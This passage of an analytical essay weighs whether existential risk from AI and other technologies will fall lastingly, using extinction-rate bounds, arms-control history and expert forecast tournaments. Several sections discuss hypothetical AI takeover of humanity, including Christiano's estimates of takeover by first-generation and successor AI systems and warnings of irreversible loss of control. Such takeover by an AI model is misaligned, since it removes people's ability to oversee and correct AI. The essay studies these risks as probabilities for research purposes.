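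Grilo has seen only guesses at the link between preventing extinction soon and reaching safety later. Rendall's 5–10% and Shulman's figure of over 50% are estimates of how likely humanity is to become safe at all, not of that link. JWS wants organizations that defend AI policy work on longtermist grounds to publish their estimates of how long the time of perils will last and how much the policy will change the risk, along with the evidence for both.

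## The historical record

No comparable danger has risen and then fallen for good, which makes guesses about humanity's chance of reaching lasting safety harder to judge. History can still show how low existential risk was before modern technology, how a few technological dangers have changed since, and how long people have kept a danger under control.

### How low the risk used to be

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use humanity's long survival to set an upper limit on natural extinction risk. They ask which extinction rates would make such a long survival very unlikely, rather than adding up the known natural dangers, because any list might leave something out. If the rate is μ per year, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−μ*t*). At a rate of one in 14,000 a year, a species would have roughly a one-in-a-million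 chance of lasting 200,000 years, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At one in 87,000 the chance is about one in ten, which gives a tighter but less certain bound.

| Record of survival | Almost certainly below (per year) | Probably below (per year) | Probably below (per century) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (modern humans) | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 0.11% |
| 315,000 years (modern humans, using older fossils from Morocco) | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 0.07% |
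| 2 million years (the genus *Homo*) | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 870,000 | 0.011% |

Ord's estimate of natural risk, 1 in 10,000 per century, is close to the lowest of these bounds. Survival alone supports a figure that low only if the record includes earlier human species.

Survivorship bias could undermine this method. Only a species that has survived can study its past, so a long record might reflect luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test this with four models of how long a species takes to become capable of science. The simplest assumes that science is equally likely to arise in any year. However small that chance is, correcting for the bias raises the bounds by less than a factor of two. The correction is small because, if extinction usually came quickly, the few species that developed science would have done so unusually early and would find only a short past. For example, if science took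 a million years on average and extinction took 1,000, the survivors would typically develop science after about 1,000 years, rather than humanity's 200,000.

Two other models let the chance of science grow over time or require several steps. They give similar results unless they make early science almost impossible. In the last model, science always takes a fixed time, and if that time is close to 200,000 years, we can infer almost nothing about the extinction rate from humanity's survival. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. At an extinction rate of one in 10,000 a year, the chance of surviving for 200,000 years would be about one in 500 million (the figure in the paper is 200 million), and they think it overconfident to call an early start to science even less likely than that. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000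 years before such behavior spread through Europe and western Asia.

Evidence that is less open to this bias agrees with the bounds for modern humans. *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years, and the fossil record contains about one mass extinction every 30 million years. Very large volcanic eruptions are harder to reconcile with these bounds, since by one estimate they occur once every 17,000 years. But people survived the worst eruption of the past two million years, 74,000 years ago.

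The bounds apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or lessened over that time. They place no limit on the risk from nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or AI, which did not exist for almost all of that period. The same method, applied to the 81 years since the first atomic bomb, can rule out only risks above about 2.8% a year, or 94% a century. If the risk had been 1 in 6 per century throughout, humanity would still have had an 86% chance of surviving those 81 years, so its survival is very weak evidence against Ord's figure. People would have to live with these technologies for about 2.3 million years before survival alone supported a post-peril risk as low as 0.01% per century with the same modest confidence.

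Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suspect that human-made risk is far above the natural level. They cite President Kennedy's view that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis was "somewhere between one out of three and even". If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the extinction risk in 1962 was more than four times the one-in-14,000 bound on natural risk. This calculation depends on Kennedy's guess and an assumed fraction, so the evidence that risk has risen is much weaker than the evidence that it was once low.

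### What to expect after a rise

If risk was low for most of history and is high now, it could stay high or fall again. In a comment under the 2022 forum version of his paper, Thorstad argued that the time-of-perils hypothesis, which predicts a fall, has a very low prior probability, meaning the probability it deserves before anyone gives specific reasons for it. He reasoned that few quantities in nature rise, soon drop to an almost unnoticeable level and stay there forever. He suggested that without an argument for the hypothesis, people would put its probability below one in a million, perhaps below one in a billion.

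A defender of the hypothesis replied that the alternatives are surprising too, and listed four possibilities:

- **Low risk:** Ord and others are wrong, and risk is not high now.
- **Constant high risk:** risk has always been high.
- **Step change:** risk used to be low, is high now and will stay high.
- **Time of perils:** risk used to be low, is high now and will fall again.

Thorstad addresses his argument to people who already think present risk is high, which rules out the first possibility, constant low risk. Constant high risk is hard to reconcile with humanity's long survival. That leaves a step change and a time of perils, both of which include the surprising jump from low risk to high. The defender saw no reason to think a step change much more likely than a time of perils, and wanted strong arguments for a step change before giving the time of perils less than a 10% chance.

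The defender looked for cases in which a person's risk of dying jumps from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5. With some infectious diseases, the risk stays high for a while and then returns to normal. When a gunman misses, the risk returns to normal almost as soon as the target gets away. In Russian roulette, it climbs with each pull of the trigger until the player dies or stops. After a "curable" cancer, the risk falls but never quite returns to its old level. The defender could think of hardly any cases of someone facing a one-in-four chance of death in period after period, and doubted that even kamikaze pilots did.

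These examples support a fall in risk, but not one as large or as lasting as the hypothesis needs. The defender admitted that personal risk rarely falls to even a tenth of its original level, and counted this as evidence against a very safe future. Personal risk also never stays low permanently, because everyone who recovers from an illness eventually dies of something else.

A critic replied that Thorstad's target was narrower than the fourth item on the list, which also covers a long danger or a partial fall. The critic also thought that many simple patterns favor lasting danger:

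- If risk oscillates, it will keep returning to high levels. The long quiet period in the past suggests only that each cycle is long.
- If risk moves at random, with rises as likely as falls, it has no tendency to return to its old level and stay there.
- If large changes are rare, present conditions will probably continue.
- If risk follows a steady upward trend, it will go on rising.

The defender conceded that leaving out oscillation was "a pretty large mistake". Prior probability might therefore justify between 90% and 99.9% confidence that the hypothesis is false, but not the 99.999% or more that followed from Thorstad's numbers. If nothing else were known, and the later risk were one in a million per century, that range would make the safety program from the earlier example worth between 20 and 2,000 centuries of human life.

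The defender also imagined waking from cryogenic sleep in the 41st century and asked whether anyone would expect that world to be as dangerous as the present one. The critic pointed out that the sleeper already knows humanity has survived. A world that lasts another 2,000 years was probably safer than people feared, but people today do not know whether they live in one.

The critic doubted that such an exercise was very useful, because the risk comes from technology and the simple patterns ignore how technology develops. This seems right. A patient recovers because the body tends to return to health, and no similar process makes a civilization forget how to build a weapon. But the number of dangerous technologies left to discover may be limited, in which case risk would eventually stabilize, though possibly at a high level. The debate shows that one in a billion is far too confident a starting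 point, but it gives no reason to expect safety.

### Nuclear weapons, the ozone layer and the climate

Nuclear arsenals are a well-measured example of a technological danger that grew and then shrank. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a regularly updated count by the Federation of American Scientists, estimates that the world had about 70,300 warheads at the peak in 1986 and 12,187 at the beginning of 2026, a fall of 83%.

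Most of the fall in the number of nuclear warheads happened in the 1990s. The total is still shrinking only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired warheads. The number available for military use has begun to grow again. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) puts it at 9,745 in January 2026, about 130 more than a year earlier.

The total number of nuclear warheads will probably start rising, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. China has about 620 warheads and is adding them faster than any other country. France has ordered an increase in its arsenal, and all nine nuclear states are modernizing their forces. Cabello (2026), in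 *¿Hacia una nueva era nuclear?*, reported for Spain's public broadcaster that Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in November and repeated that nuclear war is neither feasible nor desirable. It is too early to know whether their meeting will change the trend.

A warhead count is also a poor measure of danger. Today's weapons are far more capable than those of the 1950s, about 2,100 of them are on high alert, and the chance that someone uses them depends on politics. Even if the danger had fallen as much as the number of warheads, reducing risk from 20% per century to 0.01% would take more than four successive falls of that size, with no reversal between them.

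The ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation, is the more encouraging case. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in products such as refrigerators, were destroying it. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out most uses of CFCs, and every country eventually signed it. The head of the World Meteorological Organization said that the layer has been recovering since 2000 and should recover fully within decades, according to *世界气象组织：全球臭氧层恢复持续见效*, a report by 王 (2026) for the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

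The damage has fallen much more slowly than the use of the chemicals, which linger in the atmosphere for decades. At the worst point of 2025, the Antarctic ozone hole was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, about 27% less than the 1990–2010 average of 50.1 million tons (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was worse, with a maximum area of 10.5 million square miles according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), though the long-term recovery remains on track. The UN's Ozone Secretariat links the size of the 2026 hole to a strong and persistent polar vortex, the ring of winds around the Antarctic, so one bad year does not mean the treaty is failing.

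The recovery still depends on people's behavior. Factories may continue using some of the controlled chemicals as ingredients for other products, and Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that leaks from this use, together with space debris, could delay full recovery by up to a decade, toward the 2070s. A reversal might also become harder to notice. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the world is losing its ability to track the recovery.

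Global warming has continued, and the ozone treaty increased one source of it. Manufacturers replaced the banned chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In the 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to cut the use of these replacements. A scientific assessment cited in the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) estimates that the amendment will avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100. Although temperatures are still rising, Ord judged in 2024 that the existential risk from climate change had fallen. This is consistent because the worst outcomes can become less likely while the ordinary harm keeps growing.

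Ozone depletion was an unusually easy problem. A small group of chemicals caused the damage, industry could replace them, and no country gained military power by keeping them. AI has many uses, no obvious substitute and great military value. In these respects it is more like nuclear weapons, where countries cooperated to make large cuts to nuclear arsenals, but their cooperation later weakened.

The time-of-perils hypothesis requires risk to fall permanently by several orders of magnitude, and no past case resembles that. Some single dangers have fallen a long way. Nobody has caught smallpox since 1978, for example, but that is one disease over half a century, and laboratories still hold the virus. The hypothesis concerns the total risk from everything, including things nobody has invented yet. People who expect AI to end the danger can fairly reply that no earlier society had such a tool,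 but this also means they cannot appeal to history for support.

### How long controls last

Even if people reduced the risk enough, they would have to keep it low. Some researchers have looked for historical effects that last for centuries. The economist Melissa Dell, for example, found in 2010 that parts of Peru where Spain had forced people to work in mines were still poorer than their neighbors about 200 years after the practice ended. If the effects of institutions often last this long, those of a good policy adopted today might too.

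The economist Morgan Kelly questioned the statistics behind many of these findings in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019). Neighboring places resemble each other in many ways, so a map of some historical practice can match a map of modern incomes even if one did not cause the other. Standard tests treat each place as separate evidence, which makes the match look far more significant than it is. Kelly took 27 published studies and replaced the historical variable with artificial noise that was similar in nearby places. In most of the studies, the noise often explained the modern outcome better than the real history. Jaime Sevilla's 2021 review of persistence research is also critical.

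Some historical events may have lasting effects despite these criticisms, but even the findings that hold up would give the hypothesis limited support. Researchers choose events that seem to have had lasting effects, whether or not anyone intended those effects. The Spanish officials who organized forced labor wanted silver, not poverty two centuries later. Someone who wants to lower existential risk needs the intended effect to last.

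Arms control offers more direct evidence about deliberate policies, though most of it covers decades at best. New START expired less than 16 years after the United States and Russia signed it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty dates from 1968 and is still in force, but its last three review conferences ended without an agreed outcome. Britain planned to reduce its stockpile to no more than 180 warheads by the mid-2020s, then raised the ceiling to 260 in 2021. In 2025 it decided to restore the nuclear role its air force had given up in the 1990s. The United States published the size of its stockpile from 2010 to 2018, stopped in 2019 and resumed in 2021, then released no new figures until 2024. These cases are too few to give a reliable average, but they fit Muñoz Morán's suspicion that few actions affect risk for more than 50 years.

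A control can outlast the agreement that created it if later governments keep renewing it. The Montreal Protocol has lasted 39 years partly because governments have amended it as new problems appeared. Renewal therefore matters more than the life of any one institution, but each renewal can fail. A control with a 2% chance of lapsing each year has a 13% chance of lasting a century without a break.

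Short lapses could keep post-peril risk high. Suppose the controls work perfectly except for one year in each century, and that year carries a 1% risk of existential catastrophe. The risk is then 1% per century, a hundred times the 0.01% in Thorstad's most favorable case. To bring the average risk per century down to 0.01%, such a lapse could happen only once in 10,000 years, about twice as long as writing has existed. An institution run by AI might manage this, but no such institution has a record to examine.

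## Forecasts and expert surveys

A forecast can show whether AI danger is brief or lasting only if it covers at least two periods. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, the alignment science lead at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade" (Fortune, 2026). This estimate covers only one period, so it is compatible both with no risk after that decade and with equal risk in every later decade, which would bring the total over a century to more than 65%.

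Most surveys also ask about a single date. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about only the next five years, and counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe. In March 2026, users of the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI contributing about three of the five percentage points, according to an updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025).

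A large 2023 survey asked AI researchers about the risk from AI both with and without a time limit. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports a mean estimate of 14.4% for extinction within 100 years. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5% for extinction or permanent disempowerment at any time. Together, the two means imply that a civilization that survives the first century faces only about a 2% risk from AI after that. I doubt the researchers meant to imply this, which would strongly support the time-of-perils hypothesis.

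The questions were worded differently, only about half of the 2,778 researchers answered the one without a time limit, and many may have given a similar number regardless of the period.

### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, mainly about geopolitics and economics. The others were experts on particular risks, including about 30 on AI. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, describes a four-stage process in which participants worked in teams to refine their estimates and written explanations. The institute gave prizes for good explanations as well as for accuracy.

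The institute could not check forecasts about 2100 in time to award prizes, so it used reciprocal scoring for the long-range questions. Participants predicted what the other forecasters would say, and those who came closest scored highest. High scorers in both groups tended to give lower estimates of risk. This is weak evidence that the lower estimates are right. Superforecasters did better mainly at predicting one another, and they are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts.

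The main AI question asked for the chance that AI would cause extinction or reduce the population below 5,000 by a given date. These cumulative figures can be converted into hazard rates. If the cumulative risk is *F*₁ at the start of a period and *F*₂ at the end, the chance of extinction during the period, for a humanity that has survived until then, is

*q* = (*F*₂ − *F*₁)/(1 − *F*₁)

and for a period of *T* years the hazard rate per decade is 1 − (1 − *q*)^(10/*T*). For the AI experts between 2051 and 2100, *q* is (3% − 1.1%)/98.9%, or 1.92%. Spread over five decades, that is 0.39% per decade.

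| Period | Superforecasters: median risk by end of period | Hazard per decade | AI experts: median risk by end of period | Hazard per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 to 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 0.03% | 0.015% | 1.1% | 0.54% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 0.38% | 0.07% | 3% | 0.39% |

The superforecasters' hazard rate rises throughout the century. The experts' rate rises until 2050 and then falls by more than a quarter, though the fall would disappear if their median for 2100 were 3.75% instead of 3%. For AI catastrophes that kill more than 10% of people within five years, which the tournament also covered, the hazard rate falls after 2050 in both groups, from 0.36% to 0.28% per decade for superforecasters and from 2.4% to 1.5% for experts.

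None of these declines is nearly as large as the time-of-perils hypothesis requires. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.07% per decade amounts to 0.7% per century from AI alone, which is 70 times the lowest post-peril risk in Thorstad's table.

However, a rising or steady hazard rate does not necessarily mean that forecasters expect lasting danger. They may expect a single brief danger without knowing when it will come, as in Cotton-Barratt's example of the sail. If the AI transition carries a 5% risk and is equally likely to happen in any of the next ten decades, the hazard rate is about 0.5% in every decade. A forecaster who expected lasting danger might produce the same flat curve.

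A follow-up survey partly avoided this problem by telling participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. Superforecasters then gave extinction a 1% chance by 2100 and 3% by 2200, while AI experts gave 6% and 7%. The experts' hazard rate falls from about 0.8% per decade before 2100 to 0.1% per decade in the following century. Whether the superforecasters' rate rises or falls depends on when the danger starts. If the risk before 2100 is spread evenly from 2022, their rate rises from 0.13% per decade to 0.2% after 2100. If all of that risk comes after AGI arrives in 2070, their rate falls from 0.33% per decade to 0.2%.

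Hadshar notes that the superforecasters' estimate of AI extinction risk by 2100 more than quadruples when they assume AGI. But the higher estimate, 1%, came from a follow-up question that did not specify a cause of extinction, and their median for extinction from all causes in the main tournament was also 1%. The change of question may account for much of the increase.

The tournament ended a month before the release of ChatGPT, and participants underestimated the AI progress that followed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines the 38 of 172 questions that have resolved so far. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy was not significantly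 related to their views on long-term risk. The results therefore don't show which group to trust about extinction. They do suggest that both groups expected powerful AI too late. If so, some of the danger they placed after 2050 may come earlier.

### Forecasts that assume rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's more recent survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), separates the speed of AI progress from its consequences. In May and June 2026, experts estimated, for each of two scenarios, the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of people within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The hazard rates below treat the first period as running from the survey to the end of 2030.

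| Period | Slow progress: median risk by end of period | Hazard per decade | Rapid progress: median risk by end of period | Hazard per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to 2030 | 0.08% | 0.17% | 1% | 2.2% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 1% | 0.46% | 5% | 2.0% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 2% | 0.20% | 10% | 1.1% |

The rapid scenario is especially useful because it fixes the arrival of human-level AI at around 2030, so uncertainty about that date can't hide a fall in risk afterward. The experts' hazard rate stays almost level for two decades and then roughly halves, to a rate that would add up to about 10% per century. They seem to expect the danger to fade slowly over decades. But even in this scenario, superintelligence might come well after 2030, so the later risk could still include a second transition.

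A rough calculation from the same survey suggests that experts don't expect more capable AI to reduce other dangers this century. Under rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, with AI accounting for about 10 points and everything else for 5. Under slow progress, experts put the risk from AI at 2% and attributed roughly 30% of the total risk to it, which implies a total of about 7% and again leaves about 5 points for other causes. However, some experts thought AI would be involved in almost any catastrophe, so they may have counted as AI risk some disasters that others would classify differently.

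### Estimates over a thousand years

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in March 2024, describes an attempt by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues to find out why thoughtful people disagree so much. Over eight weeks in 2023, 11 people concerned about AI risk and 11 skeptics read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in calls. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community.

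The two groups' views on the main question hardly changed. The median estimated probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 25% to 20% among the concerned and from 0.10% to 0.12% among the skeptics. The question covered only extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, so it excluded an AI takeover that kept a large population alive.

At one participant's suggestion, the project also covered the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes: extinction caused by AI, a fall in population to less than half its 2023 level, and a fall in typical well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale. The table gives each group's median estimates and the equivalent hazard rates per century.

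| Period | Concerned: chance of a bad outcome | Hazard per century | Skeptics: chance of a bad outcome | Hazard per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2100 | 35% | 43% | 7.6% | 10% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 4.6% | 12% | 13% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 0.2% | 20% | 3.4% |
| No bad outcome in 1,000 years | 60% | | 70% | |

The groups' estimates for the wider set of outcomes over the whole millennium were close, at 40% and 30%. The wider definition narrowed the gap more than the longer period did. For the period to 2100, their estimates differed by a factor of about 170 for existential catastrophe, but by a factor of less than five for the wider set of outcomes.

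The forecasters most concerned about this century gave the forecasts that best fit a time of perils. Their hazard rate falls more than 200-fold after 2200. The skeptics' rate rises in the next century and is still 3.4% per century long afterward, so skepticism about AI risk in this century doesn't imply optimism about the far future. If these were rates of existential catastrophe and each group's final rate continued forever, cutting this century's risk by two percentage points would be worth about 10 centuries of human life by the concerned group's estimates and about half a century by the skeptics'.

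However, the skeptics may expect a late transition rather than a lasting danger. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force determining the future was 2045. The skeptics' median was 2450, and three of the 11 skeptics answered "never". The skeptics expected AI to take much longer to master physical tasks and to spread through the economy. One said he would judge the risk very differently if the question concerned later centuries. The skeptics' estimate for 2200 to 3023 could reflect a single transition at an unknown date in that period.

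The concerned group's figures are easier to interpret, because they cover a long period after the date when most of the group expected AI to displace humans. They are direct evidence that these participants think AI danger will be brief. Even so, 0.2% per century is 20 times the lowest rate in Thorstad's table. That figure overestimates existential risk from AI because it covers a wider set of outcomes, but it also leaves out dangers unrelated to AI.

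Two concerned participants disagreed about whether successful control of powerful AI would make people safer. The project asked how they would change their estimates if the world economy grew by more than 15% in any year before 2070. Stella (the report uses invented names) would put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 1% with such growth and about 20% without it. She reasoned that the growth would show that people could control very capable AI, so a catastrophe would happen only if their methods failed on a later system. Vincent would put the risk at 60% with such growth and 14% without it, because the growth would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous. Of the 22 participants, ten thought rapid growth would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower the risk, and four saw no effect.

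### Christiano's breakdown

In 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano published one of the few individual estimates that distinguish takeover by the first powerful AI from takeover by its successors. He gave a 15% chance that AI systems built by humans would take over, and a further 7% chance that those systems would not take over but would build smarter AI that eventually did. If the first systems do not take over, the chance of a later takeover is 7/85, or about 8%. Christiano thought almost all of the takeover risk would come within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete.

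Christiano forecasts a short period of danger with more than one transition, and his forecast depends on people continuing to try to prevent a takeover. He put the chance of takeover by human-built systems at about 50% with no such effort, and at perhaps 80–90% if nobody ever made one. People would then have to keep working after the first transition to keep the risk low.

Christiano also considered dangers other than takeover. He gave a 46% chance that humanity would somehow irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI, about 24 points more than his takeover estimate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists the 46% alongside other people's figures for AI doom, with a warning that many of them have no stated time frame and use different definitions. The list omits that Christiano's figure covers ten years from an unknown date and that more than half of it does not involve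 a takeover.

Christiano has since become more worried about the near future. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". His warning is about when the danger starts and includes no new estimate of how long it will last.

### How much the numbers can bear

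The hazard rates in this section come from medians of separate questions, so they may not match any one forecaster's view. Suppose three forecasters each expect a 3% risk, but one places it all before 2050, one between 2050 and 2100, and one after 2100. Their median risk is zero by 2050 and 3% by 2100. The group appears to expect all the danger in the second half of the century, though only one member does. The skeptics' medians for the next thousand years have a related flaw, since they add up to 109.6%. Scaling them to 100% lowers the skeptics' hazard rate after 2200 from 3.4% to 3.0% per century but does not change the pattern.

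Very small probability estimates are even less trustworthy. One skeptic in the collaboration raised an estimate a hundredfold, from 0.000001% to 0.0001%, and described the last step as having "frankly very little in the way of logic". Another changed one by a factor of a thousand to correct a typing error. The time-of-perils hypothesis depends on whether later risk is 1%, 0.01% or one in a million per century, and people have no practice in telling such rates apart.

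Events will not soon show whether the superforecasters or the experts were right. More tournament questions resolve in 2030, including some about AI progress, but survival until then will provide almost no evidence about extinction risk, because it would favor the superforecasters' median over the experts' by a factor of only 1.0002. Forecasts for 2200 will remain untested for another 174 years, and nobody will be able to score them if humanity is extinct by then.

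## What AI systems and institutions have shown since 2025

Some premises of the argument that AI will end the danger are easier to check than long-range forecasts, because they concern systems people already use. The argument requires AI to become capable enough to deal with the other risks. AI also has to help defenders more than attackers, stay aligned as new models replace old ones, and give someone the power to restrain any system that goes wrong. A year or two of evidence is most informative about the first premise, because AI has to become capable enough only once, while the other three premises have to hold for as long as humanity lasts.

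### Whether AI will be capable enough

The singularity hypothesis, the most ambitious view of future AI capability, holds that accelerating growth could leave AI as far beyond humans as humans are beyond mice. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that the growth could continue through the many further rounds of improvement that the hypothesis requires.

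Research gets harder as it proceeds because the easy discoveries are made first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced over 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Computer chips improved steadily from 1971 to 2014, but only because companies spent enough to make up for an 18-fold fall in research productivity. AI could supply more researchers, but they would still run out of easy discoveries.

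Bottlenecks are another obstacle. If AI could speed up nine tenths of a process without limit but not the rest, the whole process would become only ten times as fast. For example, chip factories and power plants take time to build. Physics also sets limits, since the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

Thorstad adds that ability does not grow in proportion to computing power. He cites Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction and protein folding.

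Bostrom's *Superintelligence* offers a simple formula for the dispute:

rate of growth in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving AI, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for each further unit of improvement. Suppose AI does all the research, so that optimization power is proportional to its intelligence *I*, and suppose recalcitrance is proportional to *I*^ρ. Each doubling of intelligence then takes 2^ρ times as long as the one before. The table shows how long a thousandfold increase (ten doublings) would take if the first doubling took a year.

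| How recalcitrance changes | Each doubling takes | Ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as intelligence rises (ρ = −1) | half as long as the last | just under 2 years |
| Constant (ρ = 0) | the same time | 10 years |
| Rises slowly (ρ = ½) | 41% longer | 75 years |
| Rises in proportion (ρ = 1) | twice as long | 1,023 years |

Bostrom uses the assumption in the first row for his explosive scenario. He supports it by supposing that AI capacity has doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that effort was far from constant and that hardware capacity is a poor measure of intelligence. In his view, recalcitrance has been rising.

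If Thorstad is right, AI is less likely either to take over the world or to save it. As he points out, slower progress gives rival developers time to catch up, so no single system, hostile or benign, is likely to gain control quickly.

On the podcast Into AI Safety, Thorstad complained that some people now defend a "weak" singularity hypothesis, in which AI reaches human level without accelerating growth. He called this an entirely different claim that needs its own discussion. But the time-of-perils argument may need only this weak hypothesis if safety comes through the kind of institution described in *AGI and Lock-in*.

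The best-known measure of progress toward human-level AI is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest had been about an hour in March 2025. On new and harder tasks with checkable answers, public models now reach up to 27 hours. If the trend continued, by late 2028 AI would complete tasks that take a person a working year, and by late 2030 tasks that take a hundred working years.

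Thorstad wrote in 2024 that nobody had supplied a plausible measure of ability that grew exponentially. Whether METR's time horizon is a counterexample depends on the unit. It has grown exponentially in hours, but METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time it takes a person, so the same progress is linear in difficulty, which is the pattern Thorstad expects. His chess example has the same ambiguity, because ratings have risen linearly but every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten.

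Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, drops that assumption and finds that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult than 2-minute ones. Extending AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The horizon's doubling time is more certain than its length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allows for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and finds that the doubling time never changes by more than 10%. A systematic error in those human times, however, could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short.

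Progress has been fastest where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, and warned that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even so, the newest models were "borderline above" the bar for this work, while those of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six leading models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the group's standard for employees.

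Developers' own records also show uneven performance. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%, though The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding for the systems that run finished models. An agent with a 46% success rate would complete ten tasks in a row only about once in 2,400 attempts, so people still have to step in often.

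In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested AI on a whole research project. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method better than a strong existing one, giving each model 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. They compared the results with a recent human-invented method that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after an adjustment for slower training. Fable's method brought no real improvement. Two newer models also failed to match the human method, even though they had probably seen the paper describing it in training, which suggests that carrying out an idea is difficult, as well as coming up with it.

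The strongest evidence against Thorstad's expectation of slowing progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasizes that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check these findings, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

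If AI cannot speed up a share *b* of the work, progress can never be more than 1/*b* times as fast. A speedup of 1.9 from AI alone would therefore mean that *b* is at most about 53%. It could still be 40%, which would cap progress at 2.5 times the old rate, or 1%, which would allow a hundredfold increase. Davidson (2026) similarly concludes in *Updates from METR report* that the report rules out the strictest bottleneck theories, but that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later. Davidson now expects full automation of AI research sooner, but has become only moderately more confident that it would lead to an intelligence explosion.

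Thorstad criticized the philosopher David Chalmers for inferring sustained growth from one early moment in the history of computing, and the same objection applies to a doubling of pace over one year. The objection fairly defends Thorstad's claim about the singularity. It does little to show that AI will stop short of human level, and he grants for the sake of argument that it won't.

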